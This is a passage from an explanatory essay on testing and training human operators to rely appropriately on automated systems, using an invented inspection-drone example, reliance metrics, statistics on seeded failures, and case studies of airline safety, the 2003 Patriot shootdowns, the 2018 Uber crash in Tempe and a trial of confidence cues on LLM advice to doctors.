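| Correct outcomes expected (of 100) | 90.8 | 92.2 | 86.6 |

Before training, the operator accepts 88 correct calls and rejects four others, two correct and two wrong. She can expect to make the right decision on 70 percent of the calls she rejects, so her expected total of right decisions is 88 + 0.7 × 4 = 90.8. After good training, she accepts 81 correct calls and rejects 16 calls, for a total of 81 + 0.7 × 16 = 92.2. After the other course, she accepts 60 correct calls and rejects 38 calls, for a total of 60 + 0.7 × 38 = 86.6.

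A trainer who looked only at overreliance would choose the course that teaches operators to distrust the system, because it has the lowest overreliance rate, at 20 percent, even though it has the worst results.

When the operator rejects the drone's call, her own answer is right 70 percent of the time. Each additional wrong call she rejects therefore gains 0.7 of a correct outcome on average, and each additional right call she rejects loses 0.3. Good training made her reject five more wrong calls and seven more right ones, for a net gain of 3.5 − 2.1 = 1.4 correct outcomes. The other course made her reject six more wrong calls and 28 more right ones, for a net loss of 8.4 − 4.2 = 4.2.

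The gain from the good course looks small because the drone was already right in 90 cases. Accepting every call would give 90 correct outcomes, and rejecting only the ten wrong ones would give 97 on average. Good training raised the operator's improvement over accepting every call from 0.8 to 2.2 correct outcomes, out of a possible 7.

### When one error costs more than another

The totals give equal weight to a missed crack and a needless repair. If a missed crack is instead 20 times as bad, the ranking depends on what the drone reported in its 100 calls.

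If all 100 of the drone's calls are "sound", the ten wrong ones are cracks it has missed. Before training, the operator accepts eight of these wrong calls and fails to find 30 percent of the two cracks she checks, which makes 8.6 missed cracks. She also wrongly judges 30 percent of the two sound joints she checks to be cracked, which makes 0.6 needless repairs. If all 100 calls are "crack", the result is 8.6 needless repairs and 0.6 missed cracks.

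| | Before training | Good training | Training that breeds distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls "sound": missed cracks | 8.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| All calls "sound": needless repairs | 0.6 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| All calls "sound": total cost | 172.6 | 104.7 | 97.0 |
| All calls "crack": missed cracks | 0.6 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| All calls "crack": needless repairs | 8.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| All calls "crack": total cost | 20.6 | 59.1 | 184.4 |

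For "sound" calls, the course that makes operators distrustful is now the best of the three. It overtakes the good course once a missed crack costs more than nine times as much as a needless repair. For "crack" calls it is by far the worst, and the operator does best with no training, because each real crack she dismisses is so expensive. A test should therefore report flagged and unflagged cases separately, and the employer should estimate the costs before seeing the results.

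The result favoring distrust also suggests that the employer has given the crew the wrong job. If the operator searched every "sound" joint herself, the total cost would be 87, lower than with any of the courses. Given those costs, the employer should want a full search or a better drone rather than a more suspicious operator.

The table leaves out the time a full search takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers rather than people, shows how to include it. In its example, a complete check takes 27 minutes and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking every draft is worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent (27 ÷ 600) of drafts contain an error, assuming the check finds every error. If it found only 70 percent of them, as the operator here did, the threshold would rise to about 6.4 percent.

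### Measures that depend on who answers first

Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten compared only people's final decisions with the advice, much as the four-outcome table does. Another ten also looked at what each person thought before seeing the advice.

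The operator's first answer shows whether the AI led her to the wrong answer or she had already made the same mistake. Suppose a drone makes ten wrong calls. In six cases, the operator had already made the same mistake and keeps her answer. In the other four, she was right at first but switches to the drone's answer twice. She has accepted eight of the ten wrong calls, so her overreliance rate is 80 percent.

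One formula in the review instead counts only the right answers that people abandoned and divides that number by all the cases in which they first disagreed with the AI. If the operator also disagreed with the drone in 16 cases where it was right, she disagreed in 20 cases in total, and her "overreliance" is 2 out of 20, or 10 percent. The same conduct gives 80 percent under one formula and 10 percent under another, so a trainer should never compare two courses by their overreliance rates without seeing the denominators.

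The plain rate seems better for deciding whether an operator is safe, because a crack that she and the drone both miss is as dangerous as one she found but dismissed because of the drone's answer. The first answers are more useful for deciding what to teach next. An operator who makes the same mistakes as the drone needs practice at finding cracks, while one who gives up correct answers needs to practice weighing the drone's evidence against her own.

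However, asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice may change how they treat it, and Holland and colleagues suspect that this affected their own results. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure. Many operators see the system's output before they have formed a view, so at least part of the test should follow the order of the real job.

The review's findings on what improves reliance are mixed, with seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect. Making people think before they accept advice and giving them a second opinion tended to help. Showing examples or the AI's uncertainty made no clear difference. A poor first impression of the AI made reliance less appropriate, much as the course that makes operators distrust the system does.

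Most of these interventions changed the task or the display rather than training people. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and most measured reliance in brief encounters. We can therefore infer little from the tally about a two-day course for professionals, but it is a good reason not to assume that a method works because it sounds sensible.

Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers pay more attention to overreliance than to underreliance. Skilled people may more often rely too little than too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates and had something at stake. The players passed up correct AI suggestions in 3.9 percent of opportunities and let wrong ones override their own correct answers in 1.7 percent.

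### Checking, takeover and recovery

A drone operator lets the drone keep flying until she sees a reason to stop it, rather than accepting or rejecting each movement. Similarly, Ebinger and colleagues treat reliance on a self-driving car as keeping the automation on and watching the road less. A test of this kind of supervision has to measure what operators check, when they step in and what they do next.

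Gor and colleagues measured the timing of such decisions, which a count of the decisions would not show. In one part of the game, AI teammates could answer without asking anyone, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. The humans could mute a teammate for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI active, but judged with perfect hindsight, 73 percent of the decisions to mute came too late and 18 percent came too early.

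To test how well an operator checks the drone's work, the trainer can record which photographs the operator opens and compare them with the drone's weaknesses. Two operators might each open a fifth of the unflagged photographs, but if one chooses at random and the other concentrates on wet concrete, where the drone is weak, the second is checking better. The trainer should sometimes pause the test and ask what a photograph showed, because the students in Berlin could open every relevant reading without taking it in.

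Testers should measure takeover time from the first visible cue, unless the system is sure to give an alarm in real use. The acceptable time depends on the hazard. Suppose the drone is hovering six metres from a pier when it loses its position and drifts towards the pier at half a metre per second. It will hit in 12 seconds. If the drone takes 3 seconds to stop, the operator has 9 seconds to notice the problem and start braking.

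An average takeover time can hide an operator who responds too slowly. If nine operators take 3 seconds and one takes 20, the average is 4.7 seconds, well within the limit, but the slowest operator has hit the pier. An operator who never takes over has no takeover time, so the trainer must record a failure rather than leave her out of the average.

A fast takeover can also lead to a poor recovery. One operator might take over after 4 seconds, steer the wrong way and pass half a metre from the pier, while another takes over after 7 seconds and stays at least a metre clear. The trainer should record the smallest distance to the structure, any wrong commands, and whether the crew list the photographs they need to repeat. She should also count takeovers in normal runs, because an operator who takes over at every gust may have fast takeover times but relies on the system too little.

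### What ten out of ten proves

An operator who catches only 80 percent of failures in the long run has about an 11 percent chance of catching all ten failures seeded in a test. A perfect score on such a test therefore does not establish that an operator catches nearly all failures.

If an operator's true detection rate is *p*, her chance of catching ten in a row is *p* to the tenth power. At a rate of 74 percent, that chance is just under 5 percent. After a perfect score, the trainer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that her rate is above about 74 percent.

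To show with 95 percent confidence that she catches at least 90 percent of failures, an operator must catch 29 in a row, because 0.9^29 is the first power of 0.9 below 0.05. If she misses one, she must catch 45 out of 46. To show a rate of at least 99 percent, she must catch 299 in a row.

The good course in the worked example has the same problem. Its graduate accepted three of ten wrong calls, which is compatible with a true overreliance rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The trainer would need to test the graduate on many more wrong calls to be sure the course had brought the rate below 50 percent.

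A test can include more trials if it uses photographs. A crew can judge 29 missed defects, mixed with other pictures, in a small part of the two hours, whereas 29 simulated losses of position, at 15 minutes each, would take more than seven hours. For an emergency like that, the trainer can certify that an operator recovered safely in two different versions of the drill, without claiming anything about her success rate.

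The arithmetic also holds only if every failure is equally hard and equally surprising. After the first failure, an operator is alert, so the next nine are weaker evidence of how she behaves when she isn't expecting one. Difficulty matters just as much. When *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, expert reviewers caught 29 percent of the smallest errors and 55 percent of the largest. A provider could therefore raise its graduates' scores by planting larger errors.

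### Rare failures are easier to miss

Failures are also far more common in the test than at work. Half the photographs in the drone's briefing were right and half were wrong. That mix is sensible for teaching, but a test that used it would overstate how well operators do at work.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches for a target when it was present about half the time and when it was much rarer, often present in 2 to 5 percent of cases. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change.

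An invented example shows how that can happen. An operator mentally scores each mark by how much it looks like a crack, and reports it if the score is above a threshold. In the test, she reports 84 percent of cracks and 16 percent of harmless marks. After months of seeing harmless marks, she raises her threshold by one standard deviation. Although her eyesight is as good as before, she now reports only 50 percent of cracks, along with 2 percent of harmless marks.

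The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. In the 2013 breast-screening study *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, clinicians missed some cancers during their normal work, when 1 percent of cases contained one, but found them when half the cases did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of missed targets quadrupled when target frequency fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

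Adding a second reviewer may not be enough to prevent missed targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed an average of 51.1 percent of targets when 10 percent of the cases contained one. Combining more people's judgements normally reduces errors, but here it led to more misses because the typical person already missed more targets than they found.

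The size of the effect for a drone crew is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies had exaggerated it. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, and bridge inspectors rarely get that feedback. The experiments covered visual search, so they apply more directly to spotting cracks in photographs than to noticing a frozen map.

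The trainer can make the test more like normal working conditions by spreading seeded cases through ordinary work. If one photograph in 100 contains a seeded miss, a test with 29 seeded misses needs 2,900 photographs, about as many as the crew review for one large bridge. The trainer must mark the altered copies so that she can remove them before anyone signs the inspection report. Because seeding makes cracks more common than usual, the crew's real miss rate may be somewhat higher than the measured rate.

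### Evaluating the course itself

Even if graduates do well, the course may not be the reason. They might have been good already, or have learned from using the drone. Suppose their overreliance rate falls from 80 to 30 percent, while the rate among similar operators who never took the course falls from 80 to 60 percent. The course then accounts for 30 percentage points of the 50-point improvement. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had no untrained group, so the effect of their 20 hours of training is unknown.

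A company that trains many crews could find out whether its course teaches operators to rely on the system appropriately by randomly assigning them to take it now or in two months, and testing everyone in between. This is fair because everyone gets the training, but the comparison ends when the second group takes the course. Giving the second group a different course of the same length avoids this. If both groups spend 14 hours with the drone and only one practises with failures, any difference comes from that practice rather than from extra flying.

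Neither group should know when the test failure will come, though everyone can agree in advance that one will occur within the next month, in the simulator or in a set of photographs. The first failure is the most informative because it is the only one that catches people off guard. Whoever scores the recordings should not know which course each operator took and should not have taught either course.

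Testing whether a course works by comparing operators who took it with operators who didn't requires more people than most employers have. Suppose 60 percent of operators overlook their first unannounced failure without the course and 30 percent do so with it. An evaluator would need about 40 operators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a difference that large. The owner of one drone with a crew of two cannot run such a trial, but can ask the course provider whether anyone has run one.

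Both groups should take another test about three months later, with a new version of the failure. The evaluator has to include people who have barely flown since the course and report how many dropped out, because the operators who return for a voluntary retest may be the most motivated. If the trained group's advantage has disappeared, the course needs regular refreshers.

Evaluators can then use records from real inspections to check whether crews apply the skills on the job. They need to know each call the drone made, what the crew did with it, and the joint's actual condition. The actual condition is difficult to establish because inspectors normally re-examine only the joints that somebody has questioned. The records will therefore contain few of the cracks that both the drone and the crew missed, and a crew that accepts every call could appear never to overrely on the drone. To avoid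 this, inspectors should also re-examine a random sample of the joints that nobody questioned.

If takeovers fall by half after the course, the operators may have stopped interrupting the drone unnecessarily, or they may have stopped paying attention. To find out which, the evaluator has to review a sample of takeovers to see which were needed, and a sample of flights without takeovers for moments when the operator should have stepped in.

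### Judging a provider's claims

A brochure for an imaginary drone course promises that "98 percent of graduates feel confident" and that "our operators catch 95 percent of failures". The first figure can be set aside, since confidence is not competence. An employer can test the second with these questions:

- How many failures, and how many people, does the figure come from? Nineteen catches out of 20 make 95 percent, but so do 950 out of 1,000.
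- How often did the same people reject the system when it was right? If the provider can't answer, its graduates may be catching failures by distrusting everything.
- What exactly did the provider divide by what? "Overreliance" can mean several different fractions.
- Who was the comparison group, and what decided who took the course? Volunteers may have been better from the start.
- Did people know that a failure was coming, and had they seen it in training?
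- What share of the test cases were failures, and how obvious were they?
- Did the operators only have to notice the problem, or also recover from it safely?
- How long after the course was the test, and how many graduates did not take it?
- Which version of which system did they use, and in what conditions?
- What has happened at work since, and did anyone check the cases in which the operator and the system agreed?

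## When training is not enough

Suppose the crew of the invented drone miss a mode change for the third time in a year. Repeating the course will help if they don't know what the mode label means. But if one person is both watching the aircraft and reading photographs, the employer needs to add a second. If nobody can read the label in sunlight, the manufacturer needs to change the display. And if nobody can fix the problem, the drone shouldn't fly where a missed mode change could hurt someone.

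Retraining is tempting because an employer can arrange it quickly without the manufacturer's help, but an employer who chooses it is assuming that the operator was the problem.

### Did training make airlines safer?

Most experiments on training are small and short. The best argument from real operations is based on the history of US airline crashes. The two researchers who made it also wrote the 26-item standard for drivers.

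By their account, the crash rate fell steeply in the 1960s because of radar and the jet engine, then levelled off. Regulators required a terrain warning system in 1974 and a system for detecting nearby aircraft in 1993, but neither produced an immediate drop. Advanced autopilots spread to about half the airline fleet between 1983 and 1996, but the crash rate did not change. It fell to its present low level in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were bringing research on pilots and automation into their courses. Pilots who tended to trust the automation over their own judgement also received "turn-it-off training".

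A lot besides training changed in those years. The researchers say little else did. They report few changes to the automated cockpit, no new regulations and no abrupt change in who became a pilot. If they were right, the timing would be fairly good evidence for training.

Terrain warnings, for example, improved. The early equipment mainly measured the height above the ground directly below, so it could give very little warning of a steep mountain ahead. A newer type, which reached airliners in the late 1990s, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. The US regulator required it in 2000 and gave airlines until 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft. Cockpit equipment and regulation therefore both changed during the years when crashes became rare.

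Manufacturers credit the aircraft for improvements in safety. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and better navigation, and its rate of fatal crashes into terrain is 87 percent lower than the second generation's. In the fourth, from 1988, computers stop the pilot from flying outside safe limits, and the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91 percent lower than in the third. These averages go back as far as 1958, so the differences partly reflect the era in which the aircraft flew. Over the last ten years alone, which is a fairer comparison, the fatal accident rate was 0.14 per million flights for the third generation and 0.04 for the fourth.

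Airbus has an interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The original A320 family belongs to the fourth generation, and Airbus puts the Boeing 737-600 to -900 in the third. Yet according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), each has lost about 0.17 aircraft per million departures over its whole service life. The A320 started flying about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so its design may be better than this suggests. Still, new designs are unlikely to be the whole explanation either.

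In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together government and industry, studied past accidents and chose measures to prevent more. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. A reference article, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, credits the team, along with new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". Some of the team's measures were training, so training and the team's work overlap as explanations for the fall.

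Better reporting of near misses is a weaker explanation for the fall. According to NHTSA (2016), operators responsible for 99 percent of US airline flying were volunteering safety data to a shared programme by 2016, but that programme began in 2007, too late to explain a fall that started in the 1990s. Older reporting schemes may have contributed.

The timing also fits the training argument poorly. Airbus says that crew resource management, which teaches pilots to work as a team, began in the 1970s and was standard practice in the 1980s, but the US crash rate was flat in the 1980s. The two researchers could reply that the lessons about automation came later and made the difference. In *Safer Skies* (2003), the US pilots' union ALPA was already asking which of several simultaneous changes had made flying safer.

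A graph of all crashes can't show whether lessons about automation prevented any, but a more detailed comparison might. If the lessons worked, crashes caused by confusion about the automation should have fallen more than those caused by, say, engine failure, and they should have fallen sooner at airlines that introduced the lessons sooner. Without such a comparison, training seems likely to have helped, but nobody can say how much. Airlines also improved their equipment, rules and training together, so their record isn't evidence that an employer can get the same results by improving only the training.

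### The Patriot shootings

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. They signalled the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, probably because its transponder had failed. They fired at the aircraft after having about a minute to decide.

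The crew did what they had been trained to do, which was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered threats in general rather than those expected from Iraq, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A better course could therefore have helped. But advising a crew to wait is dangerous when a missile may be coming at them, unless they can tell a real missile from a false alarm. Even a more sceptical operator would have had almost no way to do that here. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not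 see the wider picture of the airspace.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. That way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles.

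With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it will give about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings will be for friendly aircraft. An operator who has correctly learned that the system is right 99.99 percent of the time will therefore trust those warnings too much.

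John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the Army and wrote about them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Tests before the war had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor prepared crews for it. Hawley wanted the Army to change the operators' role to give them real control over engagements, and to replace rote drills with training that builds expertise. In his view, supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the operator has to recognise the unusual cases in which the machine is wrong.

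Each of these changes depends on the other. Teaching crews to doubt the system without giving them a better picture of the airspace might have made them hesitate over real missiles as well. If the Army had only tightened the criteria, crews would have kept trusting any output from the new software.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

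The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking for false alarms, so the driver got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

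Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

The driver had spent much of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before impact. The safety board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Rough arithmetic supports this. At 44 miles per hour, a car covers about 20 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, the car needs a little under 60 metres to stop, which is the distance it covers in about three seconds at that speed. A driver who noticed Herzberg four seconds away could therefore have stopped, but the alert came too late for a driver who waited for it to begin braking.

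More training could have helped only to a limited extent. The driver had completed Uber's course, and company rules banned phones, so she already knew to watch the road. A better course might have made her practise with failures that come without an alert, and might have taught her a habit such as naming each possible hazard aloud. Both would have been worth trying, but no experiment has shown that drivers keep up such habits through months of shifts in which almost nothing happens.

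The job made inattention likely. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg. People's vigilance drops after about that long, and test drivers had to keep watch for hours. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

The safety board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber later went back to two people per car, monitored drivers' attention as they drove and left the emergency braking on.

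Adding a second person doesn't reliably prevent errors, since crews of two still made automation errors in the flight simulations. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have said something about the television programme. Attention monitoring deals with distraction more directly. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an analysis of 143 aviation incidents between 1986 and 1992, in which distraction by another task was the most common reason for failing to monitor. A course that lowers trust in the automation won't do much to prevent that kind of distraction.

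### Adding a warning to the advice

Designers can also change what operators see when they have to decide. The researchers who found that flawed advice misled doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI have since tested such a change. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

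Doctors in one group saw only the recommendations. Those in the other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a coloured light for each case. The light's colour depended on confidence ratings that three language models gave the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were the maximum, and orange otherwise. If the usual accuracy were 80 percent, for example, ratings of 90, 70 and 60 would average 73 and turn the light red.

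Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the reported figure. The paper is a preprint and has not yet gone through peer review.

Every doctor in the trial had already completed at least ten hours of training in using language models, so the result shows what the cues add to training. It is not evidence that the cues could replace training, because the trial included no untrained doctors, who might not know what to do when a light turned red.

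As in the earlier trial, the score combines cases with sound and flawed advice. If the cues helped only with flawed advice, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. But doctors could also have reached the same total by doing much better on the flawed cases and slightly worse on the others, because an orange light had put them off a correct answer. An employer would want to know which happened.

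The cues may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, and another language model may easily spot a planted error. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one, since developers train them on similar material. The light could then be green even though ChatGPT is wrong. Before adopting the cues, a hospital should test them on mistakes the model makes on its own.

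### Whose problem is it?

Some critics think that blaming training shifts responsibility from a system's designers to its operators. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her description. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

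These critics can also cite Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, and the 737 MAX, whose makers relied on pilots to cope with a function that one bad sensor could trigger. If designers know that people will stop watching, they should treat this as a property of the system and plan for it, as they do for metal fatigue. Gawron's lessons for designers include "designing for failure".

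Others think that no interface can remove the need for understanding. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of them serving US military officers, complain that nearly all the work on trustworthy AI goes into the technology. They want operators to learn the machine's limits and their own tendency to take more risks with equipment that feels safe. Courses about automation bias have had mixed results with students and pilots, so their claim that research has repeatedly proven the value of such awareness training is too optimistic. Besides training, they ask for monitoring of operators, gradual introduction of new systems and designs that allow for human behaviour.

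Changes to the interface have also had mixed results. Explanations of an AI's reasoning have helped doctors correct its errors in some experiments, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to check. Designers may therefore achieve more by making the output easier to check than by explaining it. For example, a second angle beside every flag may help the drone's crew more than a paragraph about why the drone raised it.

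*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced despite the bad advice, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. Their expertise also came from years of practice, which a two-day course cannot replace.

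Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard first, then guard against it, and use training for whatever risk remains. That order seems right here, particularly when the operator has only seconds to act. But a crew flying under a bridge this month can't wait two years for a new display, and designers can't foresee every failure. Training is a reasonable stopgap for a known design fault if the employer also limits the work and sets a date for the repair, since a stopgap with no end date tends to become permanent.

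### Questions to ask before ordering another course

Investigators who know the outcome of a failure tend to find the warning signs obvious. The employer should therefore show a recording of the incident to several trained operators who don't know how it ended. If most of them also miss the problem, retraining the operator who missed it at work is unlikely to be enough.

1. Could an alert, well-informed operator have noticed the problem in time? Suppose the invented drone loses its position two metres from a pier, rather than six as in the takeover example. The operator then has one second to react instead of nine. No course will make that safe. The drone needs a way to stop itself, or it has to stay farther from piers. If it can't do the job from farther away, the employer should withdraw it from that job.

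2. Could a real person have stayed that alert for the whole shift? In Tempe an alert driver could probably have stopped the car, but the job was a poor way to keep anyone alert. If the crew miss cracks mainly in the last 500 of 3,000 photographs, they know what a crack looks like and need shorter sessions or another reader.

3. Would she have known what to do? If she pressed "hold" because nobody had taught her that the drone would drift, she needs training. If she had practised the right response many times and still pressed "hold", the manufacturer should disable the button whenever the position signal fails.

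4. Did she have the authority and the means to do it? A crew member who sees the danger but must telephone a manager before stopping the flight needs a different rule. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information to tell whether they should. An operator whose only control is a tablet with a two-second delay may have everything except a way to act in time.
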